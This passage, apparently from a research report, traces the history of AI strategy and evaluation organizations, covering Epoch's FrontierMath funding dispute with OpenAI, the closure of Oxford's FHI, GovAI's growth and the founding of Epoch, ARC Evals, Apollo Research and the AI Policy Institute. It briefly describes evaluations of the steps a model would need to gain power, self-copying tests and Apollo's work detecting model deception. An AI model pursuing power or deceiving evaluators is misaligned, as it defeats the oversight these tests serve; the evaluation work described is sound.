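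Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

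The obvious worry was that OpenAI could train o3 on the answers. Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, said that OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. Readers of the forum post raised the subtler problem that a company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. Suppose 20 versions would each solve 10% of such problems on average. On a test of 290 problems, chance alone moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would typically score a little over 13%. If some versions really are better, the company also learns which changes to keep, and its rivals can't do the same.

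An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. One participant in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* found this believable because little time had passed between the creation of the problems and the announcement of o3. Epoch's lead mathematician also thought o3's score was legitimate, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. The economist Paul Romer was more critical, writing in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark and received privileged access in return, and that many people had not believed its score.

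In Epoch's own test, published in April 2025, o3 scored about 10%. *Nobody's Perfect* gives Epoch's possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have surrounded the model with better software, let it compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch used. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, it would have scored only 16% on that set, assuming the larger set included the smaller. More computing is a likely reason, since the version of o3 that OpenAI released was less powerful than the one it had tested in December. The gap is therefore not evidence of cheating. It shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed a client, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated it as a reason to scrutinize benchmarks more.

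Epoch apologized and changed its rules. It promised to tell contributors before they started who was paying, and to disclose any company's access to the data. In June 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models, and committed to owning its future benchmarks. Epoch's *Funders* now includes, in its list of questions about partners, whether Epoch will have full editorial independence.

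Few customers seem to have left after the dispute. Google DeepMind and xAI later hired Epoch to evaluate models, OpenAI remained a client, and the EU's AI Office consulted Epoch in 2026. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, its largest grant to Epoch so far. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still charts the scores, with a note about OpenAI's funding and access. Some potential clients may have stayed away without any public record of it, and several forum readers said that they or others would trust Epoch less. But most users evidently cared more about getting the numbers than about whether Epoch was perfectly independent.

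The mathematicians had more reason to feel wronged. One forum participant said that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI. Some contributors may also have thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, and would have refused to help a company improve its models. Epoch's apparent independence probably made the mathematicians easier to recruit. This is some evidence that looking neutral was valuable, although they were contributing to Epoch's work rather than using it.

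### Choosing what to measure

Choosing what to measure is a strategic judgement, even for an organization with no conflicts of interest. Tracking training compute makes compute easier to regulate. Testing whether models can copy themselves draws attention to AI takeover, while counting people wrongly refused loans by an algorithm would draw attention to discrimination. Epoch admits it has "an opinionated view" of which questions matter most, and says this led it to study early on whether AI developers would run out of training data. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures.

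Porter's history includes a conflict of this kind between the Army Corps, which was responsible for flood control during the New Deal, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which was responsible for irrigation. Each produced cost-benefit analyses that suited its own mandate. A hypothetical dam might cost $100 million, prevent $130 million of flood damage and deprive farmers of water worth $50 million. An agency that counted only floods would find a net benefit of $30 million, while one that also counted the farmers' losses would find a net loss of $20 million. They would disagree about which effects to count, so measuring the floods more precisely would not resolve the dispute.

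A defender of single-service organizations can answer that outsiders can still check the method. Someone who thinks compute is a poor guide to danger can say so while accepting Epoch's figures, or can collect different ones. Openness about the choices can even help a field. Ravetz thinks environmental risk assessment is stronger for admitting that values and assumptions affect its numbers, which everyone in the field knows.

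This answer works well for Epoch's public datasets but less well for secret tests. Epoch publishes its code for running FrontierMath and its instructions to the models, but it keeps nearly all the problems private because models could otherwise learn the answers in training. In June 2026 it announced that 42% of the problems had contained errors. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338, of which only 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Outsiders could have found few of these errors themselves, so for a year and a half they had been relying on Epoch's judgement, much as they would have relied on a strategist's.

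Epoch has since avoided the need for secrecy by using problems that nobody has solved, so a company that pays for the test can't get the answers in advance. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom took 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Anyone can trust the checking, whatever they think of Epoch. But Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and an easier selection would have made the same model look much more capable.

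## The case that generalist groups shrank for other reasons

The generalist groups may already have been failing or splitting up for reasons unrelated to single-service organizations. If so, the single-service organizations didn't displace them, even if they later served some of the same people. The explanations so far depend on single-service organizations having had some advantage over the generalists, such as results a funder could check or numbers an official could quote.

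If specialists displaced the generalists, the generalists should have lost grants, staff or attention to them, mostly after the specialists appeared in 2022. If the generalists shrank for other reasons, the decline could have started earlier, and their money and people should have gone elsewhere or stayed unused. FHI is the best case to check because it was prominent and several of its former staff have described its end in detail.

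### FHI's last years

The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI became larger than the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it, and that most of its researchers were not philosophers. Every grant and appointment still had to pass through the faculty's administration. Flynn once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about two working days.

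The delays could stop a project altogether. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day and advised several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to produce worldwide forecasts that could warn of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the money was for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

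From late 2020, FHI could no longer hire or raise money freely, although it could sometimes negotiate exceptions. It could have survived the fundraising freeze alone. In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, one commenter estimated that FHI still had at least £10 million in the bank. At £80,000 per person per year, that would have paid 40 staff for about three years.

The hiring freeze did far more damage because FHI relied on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. If 30 of the 40 staff were on first contracts of three years, with end dates spread evenly, and the other ten stayed throughout, ten contracts would end each year and seven of those ten people would leave. With no new recruits, FHI would shrink to 33 people after one year, 26 after two and 19 after three, even if nobody resigned. In reality, FHI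 probably tried to keep more people than usual during the freeze, but others left early and its largest team departed in 2021.

By June 2022, when the operations manager Tanya Singh left, FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Singh had sometimes worked 22 hours a day, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it worse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which annoyed the university. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticized his management. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter was meant for FHI's staff and allies,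 but it reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that this set FHI back about a year.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic had found an email he sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He published the email with an apology that called it disgusting, but some FHI staff disapproved of the apology too. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. The remaining staff wanted to know about FHI's future, but the university would discuss that only with the director. In August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

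To save the institute, senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to manage it, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. Many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, and none of the plans worked out. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, found out in March 2024 that FHI was closing, when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision.

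FHI had therefore lost years of growth by the time the specialists arrived. Their arrival might have made it harder for FHI to recover, but FHI could barely hire and would have struggled anyway.

### Disagreements about who was to blame

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty in its closing statement. Flynn went further in the discussion of Sandberg's report, writing that Oxford had killed FHI over several years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another former administrator, replied that the breakdown was not one-sided, and that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty had probably contributed most. He also criticized FHI for praising people who worked absurd hours instead of fixing the arrangements that made those hours necessary. He thought the arrangements could still have been fixed during his time there.

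Sandberg accepts part of this criticism. FHI did not invest enough in university politics, and it repeatedly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept its informal structure too long. A group of 40 can't settle everything in conversation as a group of four can. It needs managers and clear responsibilities, and Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to make that change. Some of its offences were small, such as forgetting to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, which left the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

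Oxford has said little in public, so most of the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Their accounts still agree on enough to make a purely one-sided story unlikely. The faculty had limited capacity to process appointments, which would explain some of its caution without hostility. But a shortage of administrators doesn't explain why the faculty would stop FHI from raising money that could have paid for more.

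People also disagreed about what Oxford was losing. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed more than a dozen ideas for which FHI deserved significant credit, including information hazards (true information that can do harm if it spreads). Another participant replied that this was a small number of papers for a department nearly two decades old, at least by the standards of an ordinary philosophy faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world."

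Some outsiders thought FHI's ideas were harmful. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, though it also included Bostrom's complaint about pressure to conform. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* welcomed the closure and connected FHI's work with a long history of racist thinking about intelligence. Such criticism may have left FHI with fewer defenders, but it cannot explain the hiring freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

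The faculty preferred recognizable academic work, much as some people say funders prefer measurable work. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute studied similarly large questions under the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. FHI may therefore have suffered after all because its work was hard to understand, but it lost support among philosophers who wanted journal articles rather than grantmakers who wanted datasets.

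At an informal wake for FHI, the philosopher Toby Ord said that its closure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. If he had moved the researchers to an independent organization then, the largest generalist group might still have been hiring when ChatGPT came out.

### GovAI after Oxford

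Sandberg writes that FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, but GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more immediate reason. DeepMind had offered GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, a senior job. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he kept his post there. GovAI's leaders had already considered setting up a nonprofit because it would involve less administration, and most of the group's members worked at other institutions.

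One reader objected that an employee of DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, would help lead research on how governments should regulate companies like Google. GovAI's staff replied that people would withdraw from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest, and that no single sector (industry, government or academia) would hold a majority on the board. By the time GovAI relaunched, Dafoe had become its president and adviser, and Ben Garfinkel was acting director. The core team had ten people and worked in the same building as FHI.

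GovAI then grew quickly. It raised $3.8 million in 2021, and Garfinkel wrote in its review of the year that leaving Oxford had made it easier to hire, raise money and start programmes. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* lists 12 people on its three-month fellowships in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 places for 2024. *Annual Report 2024* says applications increased more than a hundredfold in three years. According to *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 17 researchers by the end of 2025, up from 11 a year earlier, and 74 people took part in that year's fellowships.

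Comparing GovAI with FHI is close to a natural experiment, because they shared a history, a main funder and a building, and several people belonged to both. GovAI, which could hire, grew during the same years in which the specialists expanded rapidly, while FHI, which couldn't, closed. The comparison isn't perfect, since GovAI had different managers and worked on a subject that governments suddenly cared about. But it is hard to see why competition from specialists would destroy FHI and leave GovAI with more applicants than it could accept.

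GovAI also became more practical as it grew. One of its staff wrote in 2021 that most of its policy research had been foundational and had rarely argued for more or less regulation. In the previous year or two, more of the work had offered concrete advice, because policymakers were starting to write rules. By 2025 GovAI's subjects ranged from the effect of AI on jobs to the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. It still chose questions across disciplines, as a generalist group does, but it described its purpose as helping decision-makers, a more modest aim than working out what humanity should do.

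Luca Righetti of GovAI showed in a 2025 study what a generalist can add to a specialist's work. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government can't judge the risk from a test score alone. Righetti combined historical cases with the judgements of experts and forecasters to convert such scores into estimates of risk. In one scenario, AI makes substantially more science graduates capable of a serious attack, and the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimated that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The reviewers' estimates were similar on average but very uncertain. Better tests would make this kind of study more useful, so evaluators and generalists can help each other as well as compete.

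### AI Impacts, MIRI and Rethink Priorities

Another generalist group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned toward strategy, or at least toward promoting one strategy, during the years when specialists were supposedly displacing it. The Californian nonprofit, which Yudkowsky co-founded, did some strategy research while Muehlhauser ran it, but concentrated on the mathematics of safe AI after he left in 2015. In late 2020 its leaders announced that the research programme they were most excited about had made little progress. In January 2024 they put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and began to seek an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than people.

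AI Impacts comes closer to fitting the displacement story. It investigated broad questions, such as how often past technologies had improved in sudden jumps. But it became best known for a survey that asks AI researchers when they expect machines to outperform people, which grew out of work Katja Grace began with Owain Evans and others at FHI. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved earlier. An organization known mainly for a survey looks much like a single-service organization, so a generalist group can become one without another organization displacing it.

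Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, which ran the 2022 survey of intermediate goals, became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in 2023, a think tank that advises on policy, much like GovAI. The change gave the team a clearer identity in Washington but moved it away from asking which overall plan for AI would be best.

Each of these groups had its own reason to change. MIRI's technical research had disappointed its leaders, AI Impacts had found a product that people wanted, and Rethink Priorities' team had a new audience in government. The growing demand for practical answers probably influenced the last two, but that is different from losing a competition with Epoch or METR.

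### Where the researchers went

If specialists had drawn people away from the generalists, former FHI and GovAI researchers should be easy to find at the specialists. Ough, GovAI and participants in the discussion of Sandberg's report together mention where ten people went after leaving FHI or GovAI since 2020. Three of the ten are former GovAI scholars whom GovAI does not name.

| Destination | People |
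|---|---|
| AI companies | Allan Dafoe (DeepMind), Anne le Roux (Anthropic) |
| Other research institutes | Nick Bostrom (Macrostrategy Research Initiative), Toby Ord (Oxford Martin School), Anders Sandberg (Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research) |
| Think tanks | Two GovAI scholars (Demos and RAND) |
| Organizations they helped to found | Stuart Armstrong (an AI safety start-up), a GovAI scholar (dialogues between American and Chinese researchers) |
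| Continued strategy research, no employer given | Eric Drexler |
| Single-service organizations | None |

If a quarter of everyone who left had joined single-service organizations, the chance that a random ten included none of them would be only about 6% (0.75¹⁰). But these ten are not random, because journalists follow famous philosophers and GovAI has good reason to mention its most impressive scholars. Dozens of junior researchers left FHI, and some may have joined evaluators without anyone writing about it. The list makes a large movement to single-service organizations unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

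The two kinds of group have some connections. Lennart Heim, who rose from fellow to staff researcher at GovAI, had co-written a study of training compute with several of Epoch's founders. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit where METR began, may once have worked at FHI. Ough mentions a period there in his book, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), but leaves Christiano out of the same passage in his article. If Christiano did work at FHI, he left long before it declined.

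Governments and AI companies seem to have attracted far more people. GovAI's former fellows have taken jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI also advertises that it has recruited senior people from the University of Oxford, but doesn't specify which part. AISI tests AI models, so one could count it as a very large single-service organization. In that case, some generalists did join an evaluator, but one that could offer them government jobs.

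AI companies may therefore have competed for staff more seriously than nonprofits like Epoch did. GovAI had to leave Oxford because Dafoe took a job at DeepMind, and le Roux left GovAI in 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. A strategist at an AI company can influence decisions directly and probably earns much more than FHI could pay under Oxford's salary rules, while a nonprofit like Epoch could not offer both.

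### Resource partitioning

Specialists can multiply while generalists disappear, even if the specialists take nothing from them. In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed a theory of how this happens, called resource partitioning. He studied American local newspapers. Many had closed as a few large papers came to dominate each city, but small papers for particular neighbourhoods or language groups did well.

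In a hypothetical city, newspaper readers are arranged by interest along a line from 0 to 100, with the largest number in the middle. Two general newspapers compete, one serving readers from 10 to 50 and the other from 50 to 90, which leaves only the 20 points at the edges for specialists. Large papers are cheaper to produce per copy, so the bigger one eventually drives the other out of business. The survivor then moves to the crowded middle and serves readers from 20 to 80. It has more readers than before, but 40 points are now open to specialists, twice as many as before. A Polish-language weekly can start at the edge without taking readers from the survivor.

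The theory predicts, surprisingly, that specialists do better as the generalists become more concentrated. This partly fits AI strategy. GovAI's share of the money from the main Open Philanthropy grants to generalists described earlier rose from about a quarter in 2021 and 2022 to all of it in 2023 and 2024. The specialists also used people the generalists seldom needed, such as engineers who could build software for testing AI agents.

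Other parts of Carroll's theory fit badly. In the theory, the weaker generalist fails because the stronger one takes its customers, but FHI didn't lose its staff budget to GovAI. It had money it could not spend. Carroll's specialists also survive at the edges of the market, while model testing was near the centre of British AI policy by the end of 2023. GovAI also did specialist work itself. It has forecast how many models will cross various compute thresholds, and it helped to build a database of more than 200 opinion surveys about AI.

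Sandberg prefers a different comparison from biology, ecological succession, in which early plants prepare the soil for later ones. His example is transhumanism, a movement to improve human beings through technology, which helped produce the rationalist community and then effective altruism. Bostrom similarly wrote that FHI had largely served its purpose, since far more people now supported work like its own. The comparison fits the history of the ideas well, but people who loved an institution have reason to find meaning in its closure. Sandberg also thinks FHI closed too early, and he hopes for more organizations like it. In a forest, later plants also tend to shade out earlier ones, so succession can involve displacement.

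The main Open Philanthropy grants to generalist groups fell by $2.9 million between 2021–22 and 2023–24, while those to single-service organizations rose by $8.6 million. Even if all the money the generalists lost had gone to single-service organizations, it would have covered only about a third of the increase. FHI, which could hardly hire anyone by then, accounts for the whole fall. Without FHI, grants to generalists rose slightly, from $5.9 million to $6.5 million.

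The staff and funding figures therefore suggest much more that specialists grew in unoccupied areas than that they drove out existing generalists, although Carroll's explanation for why such areas are unoccupied does not apply here. But the figures cover only groups that existed. Someone who might have started a new FHI in 2022 could have started an evaluation company instead, without any institute losing a grant or a member of staff.

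## What the founding records of the new organizations show

The founders of Epoch, ARC Evals, Apollo Research and the AI Policy Institute could have started strategy institutes instead. Their launch announcements, job advertisements and interviews give some idea of why they didn't. Each of the five explanations implies something different about when the organizations started, what reasons their founders gave, who first funded them and who first used their work.

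| Explanation | Founding date | Stated reasons | First money | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders preferred measurable work | Soon after a funder took an interest | Results a funder can check | A large philanthropic funder | Often the funder itself |
| Strategy research was yielding less | After the yield fell | Frustration with theorizing, or a wish to answer questions that theorists had raised | Anyone | Researchers and strategists |
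| Policymakers wanted numbers and tests | Spring 2023 or later | Officials' need for evidence | Public bodies, or donors who care about policy | Officials |
| A narrow service looked neutral | Any time | Serving people who disagree | Donors with differing views | Opposing sides of a debate |
| Generalists shrank for other reasons | Unrelated to the generalists' decline | Nothing about replacing them | Money the generalists would not have received | Anyone |

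Some of these predictions are much more informative than others. Open Philanthropy gave more to this field than anyone else, so it would probably have supported most new organizations, whatever had inspired them. Suppose it would fund 95% of the organizations its own preferences inspired and 80% of the rest. Learning that it funded a particular organization then raises the odds that its preferences were the cause by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A founding date in 2022 is far stronger evidence, because it rules out interest that officials first showed in 2023 as the cause.

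### Epoch

Jaime Sevilla began a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, and had time to think during the pandemic restrictions. He told Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, that he was surprised to find nobody systematically analysing trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had once heard him give a talk about AI at school, spent their spare time searching hundreds of papers for how much computing power and data important models used. Sevilla then paused his PhD and asked for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022. The response was enthusiastic, and Sevilla looked for donors. At a retreat that April, the volunteers decided to form an organization and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll.

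Open Philanthropy was involved before it made its first grant to Epoch in June 2022. In Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla recalls that Open Philanthropy asked him to help develop its own models of AI and funded his side projects while he did so. It was therefore an early user as well as an early funder. Open Philanthropy helped turn the data project into an organization, but it didn't choose the topic. By Sevilla's account, the project had already produced publications and attracted collaborators when the offer came.

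The seven founders had backgrounds in fields from physics to software engineering, and several had ties to generalist groups. Tamay Besiroglu had worked at FHI, MIT and the forecasting site Metaculus. He was not among the ten people whose later jobs were counted earlier, so at least one person from FHI helped found a single-service organization. Lennart Heim worked at GovAI. Sevilla is an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, another generalist group, according to CSER's *Jaime Sevilla*.

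Epoch's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, whose own AI governance team did generalist research. Rethink Priorities received donations on Epoch's behalf and handled much of its administration, help that Epoch called a core part of its success. By early 2023, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees.

The founders don't seem to have given up on strategy. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI said that when and how transformative AI will arrive are "core questions for informing AI strategy decisions". Two of its first publications were guides to existing models of AI timelines, including a model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. By then *The Economist*, the website Our World in Data and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had all featured the group's compute data. The OECD's interest shows that at least one official body wanted such numbers before ChatGPT,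 but nothing suggests that it asked anyone to found Epoch.

### ARC Evals and METR

Beth Barnes started ARC Evals in 2022 with Paul Christiano, inside the research nonprofit he had founded. Barnes had previously worked on forecasting AI progress with DeepMind's chief scientist and on alignment at OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. That work was at AI companies, so ARC Evals' leader did not come from a strategy institute.

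The project's earliest detailed statement of purpose is in a job advertisement that the Alignment Research Center published before ChatGPT came out. Barnes's team wanted to understand what dangerous AI would look like, estimate how far away it was, and create measurements that AI companies could use in their commitments. For example, a company might promise that once a model reached a certain level of capability, it would not train a larger one without first meeting a certain standard of alignment.

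To design the tests, the team first worked out the steps a model would need to take to gain power, similar to those ARC later tried with GPT-4. The team then tested current models on each step and looked for what stopped them. It also planned to check its forecasts on older models by predicting from one generation what the next could do, then comparing the predictions with what happened.

This supports the view that strategy research had succeeded well enough to give specialists something to do. The advertisement sought researchers who could "translate abstract stories about risk into concrete measurements of existing models". The stories came from theorists, and the commitments were part of a plan for managing AI. AI companies were the intended users. The advertisement listed experience with regulation only as an optional skill, alongside experience of company politics and reasoning about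 the overall strategic situation.

Measurement may also have appealed to people because strategists disagreed. Muehlhauser had found few policies that veterans of the field agreed would do more good than harm. Someone unsure which policies to support could still feel confident about testing models, since better information would be useful under most plans. A later advertisement, ARC Evals' *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, described understanding the dangers of AI as "robustly good for civilization".

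It is unclear who first paid for the project, though Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million in general support in November 2022. Karnofsky advised Barnes, so Open Philanthropy knew about the work. Karnofsky may have encouraged it because its results would be easy to judge, because he thought companies needed the commitments, or both.

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and did so that December. By then the project was more than a year old, and its partners were still two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR (2023). This suggests that official demand did not create it, although treating December 2023 as its founding date could give that impression. A week after announcing its independence, ARC Evals published a description of "responsible scaling policies", a developed version of the 2022 idea.

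### Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023, the same month as the Senate hearing on AI, but the hearing can't have been the main cause because Apollo already had a team of eight and promising early experimental results. Its director, Marius Hobbhahn, had helped found Epoch and was doing a PhD in Germany. A grant write-up titled *Marius Hobbhahn* records a nine-month stipend of $30,103, awarded in July 2022, for AI safety research alongside the PhD. Hobbhahn also wrote a paper with Barnes that year. The founders of three of these four organizations therefore belonged to a small network, and their decisions weren't independent.

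Apollo Research's founders chose to focus on deception because they thought it was a crucial step in many catastrophes and that detecting it was the most tractable way to reduce the danger. They also hoped that demonstrating dangerous abilities would shift the burden of proof from safety researchers, who had to show that models were dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that their models were safe, as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers do. They described their approach as "narrow and deep", in contrast to ARC Evals' broader range of tests, so a single service was already dividing into smaller specialities.

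Apollo Research launched with starter funding from a source it did not name, and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. The following month, Open Philanthropy granted it $1,535,480, slightly more than that estimate. The grant is consistent with a funder eager to support evaluations. But about half of Apollo's research agenda was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the founders admitted that nobody could yet use it effectively on the most advanced systems. A funder who cared mainly about predictable results might have hesitated. Rethink Priorities was the fiscal sponsor here too.

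Apollo Research's founders included lawmakers in their plans from the start, though they put more emphasis on auditing AI companies. Yet one of the organization's first known outside users was a government body, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. The write-up of Hobbhahn's stipend mentions a partnership with the taskforce, which existed under that name only until November 2023, so the government took an interest in Apollo within months of its launch.

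In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), Hobbhahn also argued for starting organizations because the field had a lot of unused talent and existing organizations were growing too slowly to employ it. None of the five explanations covers this reason. It could help explain why the new organizations offered a single service, because people can divide up the work of building tests. The founders wrote that their agenda was held back by a shortage of engineers and hands-on researchers, not by conceptual questions. By contrast, Flynn had thought it almost impossible to predict who would be good at disentanglement research, so a strategy institute would have struggled to take on dozens of newcomers. Hobbhahn admitted to being biased, having just started such an organization.

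The founders left some strategic questions to others. When a reader of the launch announcement asked what should happen after a test finds a dangerous ability, Apollo Research agreed that people had neglected the question and mentioned forthcoming work by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Markus Anderljung of GovAI had publicized. A test is of limited use without an answer to that question, so Apollo Research needed somebody to keep doing broader work.

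### The AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson had close to a generalist's training, but he founded an organization whose main product was surveys. He had co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and a company that provided personal assistants. He had spent the other half of his career researching sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk.

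Colson's reasons were openly political. The AI Policy Institute launched in August 2023 to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. It promised to analyse proposals from Schumer, Blumenthal and two House members, so it was responding to a debate that had already begun in Congress. But it admitted that voters still cared less about AI than about other subjects, so Colson was trying to create demand for regulation as well as satisfy it.

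Polls were also a way for an unknown organization to get meetings. The institute planned to use them to establish itself as an expert on AI policy, build relationships with lawmakers and then recommend legislation. With only a strategy paper, the institute might have found it harder to attract attention, especially since few people in Washington had heard of its founder.

Journalists appear to have been the first to use the polls. The institute's public relations firm offered the polls as exclusives to technology reporters and new AI newsletters, according to Slingshot's *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*. Many journalists were still learning about the subject, and a poll gave them a ready-made story. The launch announcement doesn't name a funder, so it doesn't show whether a donor had asked for polling.

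### How the explanations fit the four cases

In the next table, "fits" means that events match the explanation's main predictions, "misfit" means that they contradict at least one important prediction, and "unknown" means that the evidence is missing. The row on strategy research has two parts because the research might have disappointed people or given them questions to study.

| Explanation | Epoch | ARC Evals | Apollo Research | AI Policy Institute |
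|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders preferred measurable work | Partly fits: early support, but the founders chose the topic first | Unknown | Partly fits: a grant came quickly, but half the agenda was exploratory | Unknown |
| Strategy research had disappointed people | Misfit: Epoch meant to support strategy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Strategy research had supplied questions | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly fits: theorists had raised the risk, but not the polling questions |
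| Policymakers wanted numbers and tests | Misfit: too early | Misfit: too early | Partly fits: lawmakers were a secondary audience | Fits |
| A narrow service looked neutral | Misfit: no claim of neutrality at launch | Misfit: the aim was to restrain AI companies | Misfit: the founders wanted to stop dangerous models | Partly fits: nonpartisan, but in favour of slowing AI |
| Generalists shrank for other reasons | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits on staff; money unknown |

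Rethink Priorities' support for both Epoch and Apollo Research is hard to reconcile with a contest between specialists and generalists, because organizations don't usually provide administrative support to rivals that are taking their audience. The administrative staff who helped may have had little to do with the AI governance researchers, but Epoch also worked closely with those researchers.

Grants from the same months are only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy favoured measurable work when these organizations began. It gave AI Impacts $364,893 in June 2022 for work on strategic questions, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*. Epoch received 5.4 times as much that month. But the difference may reflect how many people each group planned to employ, and three months earlier Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities a larger grant than either, for AI governance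 research.

### Causes of founding and causes of growth

An explanation that doesn't account for an organization's founding can still explain why it grew. A bakery might open because its owner likes baking and expand because an office block goes up next door. Similarly, governments and AI companies that had nothing to do with the first decision to collect data or test models could have made those services much larger.

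The first grant to Epoch AI accounts for only 4% of the $47.8 million that Epoch lists from Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, between June 2022 and October 2026. Epoch dates one grant, of $4.1 million, to April 2024, but the earlier comparison of grants didn't include it in that year. Including it raises the single-service total for 2023 and 2024 from $10.6 million to $14.8 million, against $6.5 million for the generalists. The single-service organizations would then be ahead even without Epoch's large grant of April 2023. The case that funders preferred measurable work is therefore stronger for the organizations' growth than for their founding.

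Governments may have contributed to that growth by making Epoch's work look useful. The Dutch government cited it in a policy document in January 2024. Heim told Henshall that Epoch's database had been invaluable to policymakers working on compute thresholds, though he was not neutral, since he had helped found Epoch. The first government client on Epoch's list is Britain's technology department, in 2024 and 2025. AI companies used Epoch's work too. According to Hear This Idea, Epoch's report on compute trends was the first source Google cited when it announced its chatbot Bard in early 2023.

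METR grew with money from a wider range of donors. In October 2024, two years after the early job advertisements, it received what it describes as its first institutional-scale support, from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organization TED. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, 57 times the Alignment Research Center's grant of November 2022. Its supporters now include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Demand from public bodies explains part of this growth, but philanthropists pay for most of it.

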